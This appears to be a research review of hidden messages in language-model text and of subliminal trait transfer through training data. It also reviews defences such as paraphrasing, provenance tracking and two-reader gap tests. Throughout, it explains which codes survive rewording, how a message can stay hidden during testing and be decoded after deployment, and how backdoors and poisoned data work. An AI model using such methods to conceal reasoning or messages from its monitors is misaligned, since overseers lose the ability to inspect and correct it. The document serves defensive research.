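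OpenAI has not disclosed how its fine-tuning service trains models, so the strong results with GPT-4.1 don't show whether LoRA matters. They are strong evidence against the claim that it does if the service trains all the weights, but are compatible with that claim if the service uses LoRA. The largest experiments by Dong and colleagues used LoRA, so they show that more data strengthens the effect, but not that the effect occurs with other training methods. The habits that passed between Gemini models did so through ordinary prose, and the meaning of that prose may have conveyed them.

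The results would be consistent with each other if the amount of data needed to transmit the trait depended mainly on the number of trained weights. A low-rank student has few ways to match the teacher's digits, so a shift along the teacher's vector is easy to find. Full fine-tuning offers many other ways, including memorising the lists, and these may work better until the data is too varied to memorise. To test this, researchers could use one teacher to produce data sets from 10,000 to a million examples, train students at every rank and with full fine-tuning, and tune the learning rate for each. They would also have to test every student under its training prompt, since a transmitted trait could be inactive without it and appear not to have been transmitted.

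## Does paraphrasing remove hidden messages and reasoning?

A developer can disable a hidden code without finding it, as the postal censors tried to do. The developer uses a paraphraser to reword the text before anything can read a message from it.

A copy of the suspect model would paraphrase the text well, but it might recognise the code and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt propose using a weaker model, which the developer can trust because it cannot read and keep the hidden information. They expect it to preserve most of the text's quality, since rewording an answer is often easier than writing one.

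A message that passes from one model to another only needs to be paraphrased once. But a model that hides its reasoning reads its own text as it writes, so the paraphrasing has to happen between steps. In the running sum, for example, the model has finished using the hidden remainders by the end of the answer and can state the result openly, in a form that any paraphraser will preserve. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore consider paraphrasing after every step or every few steps.

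### Encode, paraphrase, decode

Roger and Greenblatt's evaluation has four stages. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewords the answer, and a decoder that knows the scheme tries to recover the string. GPT-4 then compares the answer, before and after rewording, with a reference answer from an older model. This last stage is needed because a paraphraser could remove every hidden bit by writing nonsense. The encoder has to write good answers too, since ordinary training would eliminate a code that made them noticeably worse.

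The encoders and decoders were hand-written programs that could call a language model any number of times. Training a model to hide information well would have been expensive, and the result would have shown only what 2023 models could learn. If the programs hide information at least as well as a future model would, the amount they get past the paraphraser is an upper limit on what that model could get past it.

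Two of the six schemes adapted watermarks, which are statistical marks that identify text as machine-written. The other four, including the sets of openings and the stated ages described earlier, worked by giving instructions to a chat model. In most tests of these four, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them.

The programs could be too strong or too weak as stand-ins for a model. They could use secret keys and long calculations that aren't available to a model writing by itself. But a model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning might exploit regularities of language that no researcher has noticed. The researchers also didn't tune their schemes against the paraphraser, because they assumed a developer would train it after fixing the suspect model's weights. A developer who used the paraphraser while training the model would lose this advantage,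 because training would favour any code that survived paraphrasing.

### Counting the bits that get through

Suppose the hidden message has $n$ bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a share $f$ of cases. Roger and Greenblatt treat every other case as a total loss, with all $2^n - 1$ wrong messages equally likely. The capacity is then the length of the message minus the uncertainty that remains after decoding:

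$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f) \log_2 (2^n - 1)$$

Here $H(f) = -f \log_2 f - (1-f) \log_2 (1-f)$ is the uncertainty about whether the decoder was right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which message was sent if the decoder was wrong.

For a 4-bit message that the decoder recovers half the time, this gives

$$C = 4 - 1 - 0.5 \log_2 15 \approx 4 - 1 - 1.95 = 1.05 \text{ bits}$$

Recovering half of the messages therefore transmits only about a quarter of the bits, because the receiver can't tell which half is right. The formula gives a capacity of zero for a decoder that guesses, which is right one time in 16. As messages get longer, the capacity approaches $fn$, so recovering half of a series of 30-bit messages transmits about 14 bits per message.

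The formula underestimates the capacity when a decoder recovers part of a message, because it counts partial recovery as failure. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates, and their conclusions didn't depend on which one they used.

The decoder is a larger source of uncertainty. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, had three recent models hide messages in 7,200 answers. In 168 of them, the model serving as decoder failed to recover the message, but a program could reconstruct it. From the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. A low score after paraphrasing may therefore mean that the message is gone or that the decoder wasn't good enough to find it.

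Decoders can also repair damage. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in four. In one case, the altered text encoded "ne", but the model returned "me". Roger and Greenblatt used random bits, which give a decoder nothing to guess from, so a message made of ordinary words might survive a partly successful paraphrase more often than their figures suggest.

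### Three bits per kilobyte

Without a paraphraser, some of the six schemes hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, the capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the two schemes that lowered answer quality the most got more than 1 bit through. The more careful of two paraphrasers received the user's question along with the answer, and was instructed to keep only what was relevant to the question. It could therefore drop a remark about the model's age as irrelevant.

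For comparison, the average Llama 2 answer of 1,274 bytes has about 783 bits of entropy. At 3 bits per kilobyte, it would carry 3.8 hidden bits, about half a percent of its entropy.

A capacity of 3 bits per kilobyte would make hidden reasoning very slow. In the shell game, the ball can be under any of five cups, so recording its position takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, which would need nearly 800 bytes of text. A game of ten moves would need about 7,700 bytes, or some 1,300 words. By contrast, the codes that models learned for this task by fine-tuning encode a value in every word or space.

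The methods with the highest capacity, in which an outside program replaces the model's random draws, are among the easiest to disrupt by rewording. The receiver has to reproduce the model's probabilities, which depend on all the preceding tokens. Yan, Meng and Murawaki (2026) point out in *Anchored Sliding Window* that most of these methods assume the text will arrive unaltered, and that changing a single token can spoil the recovery of everything after it.

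Even when the average is only 2 bits, a complete message can sometimes get through. One of Roger and Greenblatt's schemes hid 30 bits at a time, usually as an invented name or acronym. In one answer, the message was the name of a fictional town, NNOLMH, which the paraphraser kept. The researchers also had a model rate how suspicious the answers looked, which exposed the most blatant ones. A version of the scheme that gave up on suspicious-looking answers still averaged about 2 bits after paraphrasing. By the capacity formula, this means a complete 30-bit message got through in roughly 8% of answers.

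Roger and Greenblatt explain this with a simple estimate. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each detect an $n$-bit hidden message with probability $q$, independently of each other. The message gets through if the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, so about $nq(1-q)$ bits get through on average. With a 30-bit message and $q = 0.9$, that is 2.7 bits, even though the paraphraser detects nine messages in ten.

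By the same reasoning, the average rises when the writer is much more capable than the paraphraser. If the decoder still notices the string 90% of the time but the paraphraser only 50%, the average is $30 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 13.5$ bits. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte applies to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with particular schemes. It isn't a limit for the models of 2026, several of which can hide a supplied message with prompting alone.

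### What rewording costs

The score was the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the reference answers. Paraphrasing lowered it only slightly on mathematics problems, by much less than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and by 8% on open-ended requests. In mathematics, the score measured how good the working looked, not whether the final result was correct.

This matters because the paraphraser sometimes changed the content. In one published example, Llama 2 wrote that 1/52 times 1/4 is 1/20, and the paraphrase corrected the product to 1/208. Such changes can also introduce errors.

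A weaker model asked to paraphrase might instead solve the problem again. To test this, Roger and Greenblatt compared the paraphrases with new solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote after seeing GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The paraphrases scored higher and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage, so they preserved insights from GPT-4's reasoning.

In October 2023, paraphrasing GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo added about 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time. Rewording a long chain of thought after every few steps is likely to add much more to both, because a model normally stores its calculations for the text it has already processed, and changing that text makes the stored results useless. Sheffield and colleagues expect developers to use the method sparingly, for instance in important security applications.

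Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it is still working on a problem may also lower its accuracy, even if the reasoning hides nothing. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing suppresses expressions of doubt, which help a model notice a mistake and return to correct reasoning. For example, a paraphraser might turn "wait, is that right?" into a confident statement. Anthropic's tests don't rule out this loss, because Anthropic fine-tuned models on the paraphrases and did not interrupt the reasoning of an already trained model.

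### Choices that belong to the meaning

A paraphraser that preserves meaning also preserves any information hidden in that meaning. If a model illustrates an idea with one of eight equally good examples, the choice can carry 3 bits, and rewording the example preserves all of them. To remove them, the paraphraser would have to find a different example, which a weaker model may be unable to do. Roger and Greenblatt give the extreme case of a large prime number in cryptographic software. The paraphraser might suspect that the number carries a message but be unable to produce another prime.

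Code poses a different problem because a weak paraphraser often can't tell whether swapping two function calls would break the program. Plans pose the same problem when their steps could be done in more than one order.

This limitation is serious because models learned steganographic reasoning most easily in the packing puzzle, where a faithful paraphrase would keep the same items in each packing and so leave every hidden bit readable. A thorough paraphraser should disrupt the formatting codes that were much harder to learn, but it would not disrupt the packing code unless it also generated new packings.

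Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that information carried by the pattern of reasoning steps often survived ordinary paraphrasing. They propose telling the paraphraser which reasoning behaviour carries the message so that it can remove that behaviour. In their tests, this closed much of the channel, but not all.

Developers can narrow these channels by restricting the choices a model has when it writes. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase. A model would have to use the standard example of a phenomenon, take its prime numbers from a common library and follow strict conventions for code layout. Sheffield and colleagues consider giving the paraphraser more freedom, so that it could replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one. Both approaches remove variety that is sometimes useful, and the second could make an answer wrong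 if it depended on the number.

### Six codes and two paraphrasers

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* tests paraphrasing against simple codes in a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model summarised a loan application and then, in a separate run, used only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. The correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, which the summary was not allowed to mention. Judging by the financial facts would give the correct decision only about 70% of the time.

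The researchers fine-tuned the model to encode nationality in one of six ways, two based on formatting, two on wording and two on meaning. The model then made the right decision every time. A copy of the original model paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each code, using either of two prompts. The lighter prompt asked it to standardise the style and keep every detail. The heavier one told it to disrupt any feature that might carry a code, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows the share of correct decisions after paraphrasing.

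| What carried the hidden bit | Light rewording | Heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| A choice between two synonyms | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral or sceptical assessment | 100% | 95% |
| A favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Light rewording fully removed only one of the six codes. It had little or no effect on the headings and lists, which a person could quickly standardise. Heavy rewording disrupted all four codes based on formatting and wording. The 74% for lists overstates how much of that code survived, because a model that had never learned it scored only 8 percentage points lower on the same summaries, down from 34.

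The 38% for synonyms is worse than guessing, so the paraphraser must have reversed the signal in some summaries. The code no longer worked for this decoder, but a decoder that corrected for the reversal would do better than chance. This supports the earlier objection that a paraphraser can change a code without destroying it.

Neither prompt did much to disrupt the codes based on meaning. The heavy version replaced at least two-thirds of the pairs of neighbouring words in those summaries, but the decisions were still almost always right.

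These results are consistent with the limit of about 2 bits per answer, because each summary hid only one bit. They show that a single bit can survive reliably and can be enough to decide an outcome. Counting bits is a good way to measure how much step-by-step reasoning a model could hide, but it is much less useful for judging the danger of a signal such as "reject this applicant", which only has to trigger a response the receiver is already set up to make.

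Heavy rewording also damaged the summaries. A language model compared 600 of them with the originals and flagged 16% for losing or changing relevant content, against 3% after light rewording. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". When the researchers paraphrased 2,000 summaries with no code in them, decisions to accept became slightly more accurate, but accuracy on applicants who should have been rejected fell from 67% to 59% because vague wording had removed some of the bad news.

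The lighter prompt was adapted from the one in Roger's 2025 search for hidden codes in Claude's reasoning, so a null result in such a test is weaker evidence against hidden codes than it looks, at least for prose. Mathematics leaves fewer choices open, though some remain, such as which method to try first. The researchers chose the six codes and trained the model on examples that followed them exactly, so the codes were probably cleaner than a naturally occurring one would be. A noisier code might be easier to disrupt by paraphrasing.

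### Rewording as translation

Decoding hidden reasoning would help a monitor more than erasing it. The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to paraphrase coded reasoning into readable text. The reasoning came from a model that tracked coin flips using "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading the coded reasoning raised that model's accuracy by 52 percentage points, but a second model, trained on the task without the codewords, gained only about 4 points from it.

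Reinforcement learning rewarded the paraphraser for reducing this difference and penalised it if the first model's answer changed. The penalty discouraged it from erasing the code, which would also reduce the difference but ruin the first model's answers. The paraphraser learned to reword the reasoning so that the second model could use it too, which nearly eliminated the difference. A comparison paraphraser, rewarded only for correct and unchanged answers, didn't do this.

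The training required problems with known answers, a trustworthy second reader and an honest effort from the suspect model, but no list of codewords. If the suspect model deliberately did badly when others tested it, its advantage over the second reader would disappear and the paraphraser would have nothing to learn from.

A developer who can't paraphrase everything can still check a sample. Sheffield and colleagues suggest running some tasks both with and without paraphrasing and looking for substantial differences in the results. This could expose sabotage that depends on careful hidden reasoning in many tasks, such as spoiling a large number of research papers. But if a model used a code only once, to start a single harmful act, the sample could easily miss it.

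## Does paraphrasing stop trait transmission?

Rewording training data can weaken a trait or spread it, depending on which model does the rewording. A developer might have a trusted model reword a suspect teacher's answers before training a student on them. But if the paraphraser has a trait of its own, its wording may pass that trait to the student.

### When the biased model does the rewording

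Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a preference can pass through phrasing alone. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. They then told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it reword each sentence about 15 times. They also told it to preserve the meaning exactly and to treat its own views as irrelevant.

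GPT-4o-mini scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those scoring 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words they associated with the animal. For eagles, the list even included "sharp", "vision" and "height". They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

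Fine-tuning on any paraphrases might change a model's favourite animal, so the researchers trained a second student as a control. For its training data, they had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase the same sentences with no system prompt, then applied the same filters. The table shows how much more often the first student named the target animal than the control did.

| Animal the teacher loved | Unrelated sentences (percentage points) | Sentences hostile to the animal (percentage points) |
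|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not statistically significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

The last column comes from a harder test. The dolphin-loving teacher reworded 1,000 sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and a student trained on the results still came to like dolphins more. Reading about dolphins doesn't explain this, because the control student, trained on neutral paraphrases of the same sentences, named the dolphin 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, which could be due to chance.

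The insults also didn't make the control student like dolphins less. Gisler and colleagues point out that paraphrasing is a mechanical task that puts little pressure on a model's preferences. Text in which a model argues for an opinion might block transmission more effectively.

The smaller effects are less certain than they appear in the table. The confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs, and the cat preference that Blank and colleagues measured varied widely across six runs. The control had no system prompt, and a teacher told to love a different animal would have been a closer match.

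### Did the meaning shift?

One objection is that the paraphrases weren't quite faithful. To check, Gisler and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5-mini, rescore samples from the dolphin and eagle sets. It rejected 1–2% of the paraphrases that the first judge had accepted. Seven of the rejected paraphrases from the dolphin-loving teacher softened or reversed an insult, about 0.3% of those the first judge had accepted. One changed "reallocating dolphin budgets" to "redirecting funds towards dolphins".

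At that rate, a training set of 10,000 would contain about 30 such sentences. These seem unlikely to have outweighed thousands of insults, and the unrelated sentences raised the preference just as much without mentioning dolphins.

Smaller shifts in tone are harder to rule out. The eagle-loving teacher used "countless" 24 times and "decide" 29 times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. Neither word has much to do with eagles, and each training set contained about ten versions of every sentence, so one sentence could account for many of the uses. Still, a slightly grander style might have a cumulative effect over 10,000 examples, and a judge that reads one paraphrase at a time could easily miss it. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, and Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out subtle differences in meaning.

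Gisler and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 nano. Training a student from another model family on the same paraphrases would help to show how the trait is transmitted. A signal in the meaning or tone should affect any model, whereas one in the teacher's own habits of phrasing should mainly affect copies of the teacher.

### The same effect in other models

Blank and colleagues transmitted a preference for tigers through paraphrases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their teacher model reworded Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and a language model then checked the paraphrases for references to tigers too subtle for a word filter to catch. When they repeated their steering-vector tests, a single vector again accounted for most of the effect, which suggests that paraphrases and numbers pass on a preference in the same way.

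Summaries, which leave a writer more freedom than paraphrases, can also carry a preference. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each biased towards an animal, summarise news stories, and filtered out references to that animal. Students trained on summaries from the whale-biased teacher named the whale almost every time, but students of the giraffe-biased teacher showed no change.

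### When a different model rewords the data

Paraphrasing has a mixed record as a defence. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues report that student models acquired a teacher's liking for a religion, a politician or a country from ordinary-looking answers. The effect survived eleven defences applied to the data before training, including a paraphraser that reworded every answer and a filter given a full description of what to look for. One of the eleven was apparently only a control that deleted a tenth of the examples at random.

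Every example came from a biased teacher, but the filters flagged at most 6% of them, close to the share they flagged in clean data. The same kinds of filter had caught every suspicious example in most of the comparison data sets, which contained cruder manipulations, so the low rate wasn't simply due to poor filters. Nearly all of the biased teacher's answers contained nothing the filters could detect when checking them one at a time.

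Paraphrasing reduced transmission more than random deletion did. GPT-5.1-mini reworded all the answers, and the researchers trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the results for each of four targets. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and target, the students named the target in 36% of their answers, compared with 58% after the random deletion. The rate fell by more than half in four combinations. It rose from 36% to 52% in one, but that rise may be chance because each figure comes from only about 50 questions.

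Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems too harsh for an average fall of nearly two-fifths. But students trained on clean data almost never named the targets, so a large part of the effect remained. The only defence that fully stopped transmission for one of the four targets was a classifier trained on samples of the biased data, which a real developer wouldn't have.

Draganov and colleagues' results may depend more on meaning than those of Gisler and colleagues. The liking passed between unrelated model families, as it would if Conmy is right that the filters left in related details. Draganov and colleagues similarly suggest that most models may learn the same associations between a subject and certain wording or framing, so a student from any family could pick them up. Paraphrasing can remove British vocabulary, as in one published example where the paraphraser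 changed "bin liners" to "trash bags", but a faithful paraphrase would keep a British example or point of view.

### Rewording the prompts

Other experiments make the effect look much easier to break. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that transmission weakened when the student's prompts were paraphrases of the ones the teacher had answered. Nief and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. Dubiński and colleagues transmitted even a tendency to cheat on agent tasks, but found that success depended on the precise set-up.

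Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested reworded prompts as a defence in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They trained student models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, written by a teacher model that preferred a particular animal. They replaced the instruction on how to lay out each answer with one of 5,184 variants written by GPT-5, but left the solutions unchanged. In many combinations of model and animal, the student still acquired the preference.

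This doesn't contradict Schrodi and colleagues' finding, because a defence can weaken transmission without reliably stopping it. The teacher's own text also stayed in the training data. Changing the prompts may hide a trait without removing it, because students show it mainly under prompts like those they trained on.

Small improvements from any defence are also hard to interpret, because preferences change during training even when the data carry no trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that preferences tended to change most for animals the model already named often, with a correlation of 0.87 for number data. Preferences sometimes jumped and then fell back, so measuring only at the end of training can miss these changes. A fair test of paraphrasing needs a comparison student trained on unbiased data, and preferably measurements throughout training.

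### Why a trait might outlast a code

A code usually needs particular symbols to arrive intact. Suppose a message uses 30 coded words and rewording preserves each one with a probability of 90%. Without any repetition or error correction, the whole message survives with a probability of

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

A trait can depend on a weak tendency spread over thousands of examples, none of which matters much by itself. In the earlier example of the cat-loving teacher, the instruction raised the probability of a 7 from 0.25 to 0.30, and the evidence of this bias totaled about 600 over 100,000 digits. If a disturbance halved that shift, making the probability 0.275, the total would fall to about 160, and the bias would still be very clear.

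More data can compensate for the loss. If each of $N$ examples pushes the student towards the trait by $\mu$ on average, with random variation $\sigma$, and rewording leaves a fraction $\rho$ of the push, then the signal relative to the noise is

$$\frac{N\rho\mu}{\sqrt{N}\,\sigma} = \rho\sqrt{N}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

Halving the push therefore has the same effect as using a quarter of the examples, so four times as many examples would offset it.

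None of the paraphrasing experiments tests this interpretation directly. The closest test is an experiment in which Tang and colleagues kept only the frequencies of a biased teacher's numbers. This would have destroyed any code in the order of the numbers, but much of the transfer survived in Pythia-160M. Far less survived in other models.

The argument also assumes that some of the tendency survives in the text. When an unrelated model rewrites a sentence completely, it may replace all the teacher's habits of phrasing with its own. Any trait that still gets through would have to be in the meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. The results of Draganov and colleagues are compatible with either explanation. A direct test would take the paraphrases written by Gisler's animal-loving teacher models, have an unrelated model reword them again, and train a copy of the original model on the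 result. If the preference disappeared, it must have depended on the teacher's phrasing.

### Holding the student back at the start

Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success by changing the training itself. They penalised the student for moving away from the original model, especially early on. At training progress $t$, which runs from 0 to 1, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

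The first term rewards copying the teacher's text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the student's. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero.

Across five small models, ordinary fine-tuning on the worked solutions raised the probability of the target animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points with the penalty. The students' gain in mathematics was nearly the same, at 22 points with the penalty and 23 without it. Applying the penalty early worked better than applying it late, which suggests that much of the transmission happens at the start of training.

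The penalty had some failures that don't show in the average. In Gemma 3 4B, the preference for wolves rose by 54 points without the penalty and still rose by 20 with it. Llama 3 8B lost about 7 points of its gain in mathematics. The researchers also tried to transmit harmful behaviour, but couldn't do so reliably in these models, so they don't know whether the penalty would stop it.

### Knowing where the data came from

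Since neither reading nor rewording the data is a reliable defence, Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced it and testing that model for undesirable traits. This avoids having to find a faint signal in harmless text, because a teacher model's preference for dolphins, for example, will usually show in its answers when someone asks about it.

Someone still has to know which question to ask, and Egan and colleagues argue that the dangerous case is a trait nobody has thought to test for. Several other defences also depend on knowing the trait in advance, including removing its steering vector and inoculation prompting, which adds the teacher's biased instruction to the student's training examples.

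Their own method looks for whatever a teacher passes on regardless of the task. A developer has the suspect teacher produce several data sets, trains a separate copy of the student's base model on each, and records how its weights change. The useful skills should differ from one data set to the next, while a trait should leave much the same mark on all of them. With $\bar{\Delta}$ for the average change and $S$ for a matrix describing how the changes vary, the estimated direction of the trait is

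$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Suppose three data sets move the student along the trait's direction by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, and along the direction of some skill by 2, 4 and 6. The skill has a larger average than the trait (4 compared with 1), but also a much larger variance (2.67 compared with 0.02). Dividing each average by its variance gives 1.5 for the skill and 50 for the trait, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

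To interpret the direction, the developer exaggerates it. Egan and colleagues did this with ten kinds of data from Qwen teachers that had a preference for an animal, and the altered students began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the right amount of the direction eliminated the preference without harming performance on the tasks. The method always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a person still has to interpret it. The researchers used one small model and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task. They haven't tested traits that appear only in certain situations.

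Records of where data came from also make it possible to compare suppliers. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, train a separate model on each supplier's data and keep only what the models agree on. In the simplest version, the probability of each possible next token $v$ is proportional to the lowest that any of the models gives it:

$$p(v) \propto \min_i p_i(v)$$

If one supplier's data has made "panda" a likely answer and another's hasn't, the combined models use the lower probability. They write new answers to all the prompts, and a new student model is trained on those answers. In a test with Qwen3-8B, one supplier's data carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other's a hidden preference for eagles, while both taught the model to end its answers with a joke. The method suppressed both preferences, and the model still ended its answers with jokes.

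It depends on the useful behaviour coming from more suppliers than any unwanted behaviour does. That could fail if several suppliers generated their data with the same model, because a trait of that model would then look like something they had all meant to teach. A developer would need to know which supplier sent each example and which model that supplier used.

The simplest precaution is to train the student from a different base model than the teacher's. Cloud, Le and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning* that traits transfer only when the teacher and student share a base model. Given the exceptions found since, this precaution should work well for data such as numbers but much less well for ordinary prose. Similarly, if the paraphraser shares a base model with the student, paraphrasing may remove some of the teacher's trait but add one of the paraphraser's.

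## What other tests reveal hidden content?

Rewording a text can destroy a hidden message, but it doesn't show a developer whether there was one. The traditional way to find out is to compare the suspect text with text known to contain no hidden message.

### No innocent sample to compare with

A classical detector compares hand-picked features of a text, such as word frequencies, with those of innocent text, or learns the difference from labelled examples. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* points out that this is circular when the text is a model's reasoning, because a developer must already be able to tell which reasoning is innocent to collect a sample of it. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies widely with the model and its training.

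A developer can instead ask a language model whether the reasoning looks suspicious, but strange wording is weak evidence of a hidden message. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used words very oddly in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether this was a code or a harmless by-product of training. Innocent-looking text can also hide a message, since one encoded with range coding would evade a statistical detector even if the detector had a perfect reference sample.

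### Comparing two readers

The same paper's alternative is to compare how much a text helps two readers. The receiver can decode the text, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. When a model hides its own reasoning, it is also the receiver.

Both readers attempt a task $X$ with a known correct answer $Y$, first without the suspect text $Z$ and then with it. If $U$ is the best average score a reader can achieve, the information that the reader can use is

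$$I(Z \to Y) = U(Y \mid X, Z) - U(Y \mid X)$$

This differs from the usual measure of information, which encryption need not reduce. A text in French contains no usable information for someone who reads only English. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' gains:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by the receiver's gain gives the share of the useful information that the sentinel can't reach.

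In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems, then acted as both a receiver and a sentinel. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel saw a copy in which each word had a 50% chance of being scrambled by Rot13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Both had to answer immediately.

| Reader | Correct without the reasoning | Correct with the reasoning | Gain (percentage points) |
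|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 32.1% | 90.9% | 58.8 |
| Sentinel | 32.4% | 67.3% | 34.9 |

The gap was $58.8 - 34.9 = 23.9$ points, so the sentinel missed about 41% of the useful information. The gap was about −1 point with no words scrambled and 59 points with every word scrambled.

The sentinel must be well matched to the receiver. A smaller Qwen model used as the sentinel solved only 15% of the problems without help and gained 78 points from the unscrambled reasoning, which made the gap −19 points. The gap was still negative when a fifth of the words were scrambled. A weak sentinel can therefore hide a real code, because it benefits so much from the parts it can read.

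The older definition of security is the special case of this one in which the task is only to tell coded texts from innocent ones, the two kinds are equally common, and the receiver always recognises the coded ones. The share of information that the sentinel cannot get is then $1 - TV$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance, which measures how much the distributions of coded and innocent texts differ. A perfectly secure code makes these distributions identical, so $TV$ is 0 and the gap is as large as possible.

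### Codes that models had learned

Codes that models have learned are a better test than scrambling words for one reader, which guarantees a gap. The coin-tracking model used the codewords "Sun", "East", "Moon" and "West". A sentinel that lacked the meanings of all four missed 92% of the useful information, and one that lacked only the meanings of "East" and "West" missed 29%. When the code consisted of only "Sun" and "Moon", a sentinel that lacked both meanings missed 70%. The last two sentinels each lacked two meanings, so the number of unfamiliar words is a poor guide to how well a code is hidden. Making a sentinel reason for longer also narrowed the gap, because it decoded the words more often.

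The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs containing a backdoor. Each backdoor opened for one secret input, which the readers had to find from the reasoning. After 5,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model found it 87% of the time, GPT-5 30% and the ordinary GPT-4.1 80%. The gap was 56 points with GPT-5 as the sentinel but only 9 with GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 may share habits with its fine-tuned copy, or that GPT-5 may have stricter safeguards. A small gap therefore shows only that this particular sentinel can read the reasoning, which may still not be in plain language.

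The normalised gap can also mislead. After 6,000 examples, it was at its maximum because GPT-5 missed all of the useful information. But the fine-tuned model itself could find only 24% of the secret inputs at that point, so the absolute gap had fallen to 24 points.

The test can also help settle arguments over what counts as steganography. In one version of the loan task, reinforcement learning led a model to write negative summaries of English applicants and positive summaries of Welsh ones. The trained model and an untrained copy both predicted the biased decisions from these summaries with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. This supports Karpov's view that such a bias is a dog whistle rather than a hidden code.

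However, the result depends on what the sentinel has learned to detect. When the researchers applied the test to the six codes from their paraphrasing experiment, the sentinel was 27 to 52 points less accurate than the receiver. One of these codes also consisted of favourable or unfavourable descriptions, yet the sentinel was right only 72% of the time. This sentinel had been trained on ordinary summaries, where the decision depends on the applicant's finances, and had presumably learned to give tone little weight.

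An unfamiliar style can also inflate the gap. With the code based on capital letters in headings, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time because it accepted almost everyone. Its accuracy rose to 65% when the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding.

### Choosing the right task

The two-reader test detects only information that helps with the chosen task. When the researchers scrambled every word of the mathematical reasoning with rot13, which doesn't change digits, the gap between the two readers in solving the problems was less than 1 point. A developer who ran only this test would have concluded that nothing was hidden. The researchers then inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the texts and asked both readers which texts contained one. The receiver was right 95% of the time and the sentinel 50%.

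The researchers recommend a set of tasks based on known threats, but they prove that no finite set is enough. For any list of tasks, someone could construct a hidden message that is irrelevant to all of them. Even the right task can fail if the test leaves out something the model will know later. Let $Y$ be a fact worth hiding, coded as 0 or 1, and $W$ a random bit that the model sees only after deployment. The hidden message is

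$$S = Y \oplus W$$

which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. During the test, $S$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $Y$ is, so decoding it helps nobody and the gap is zero. Once the model sees $W$, it can recover $Y$ exactly. In practice, $W$ could be any sign that the model is in real use and no longer being tested.

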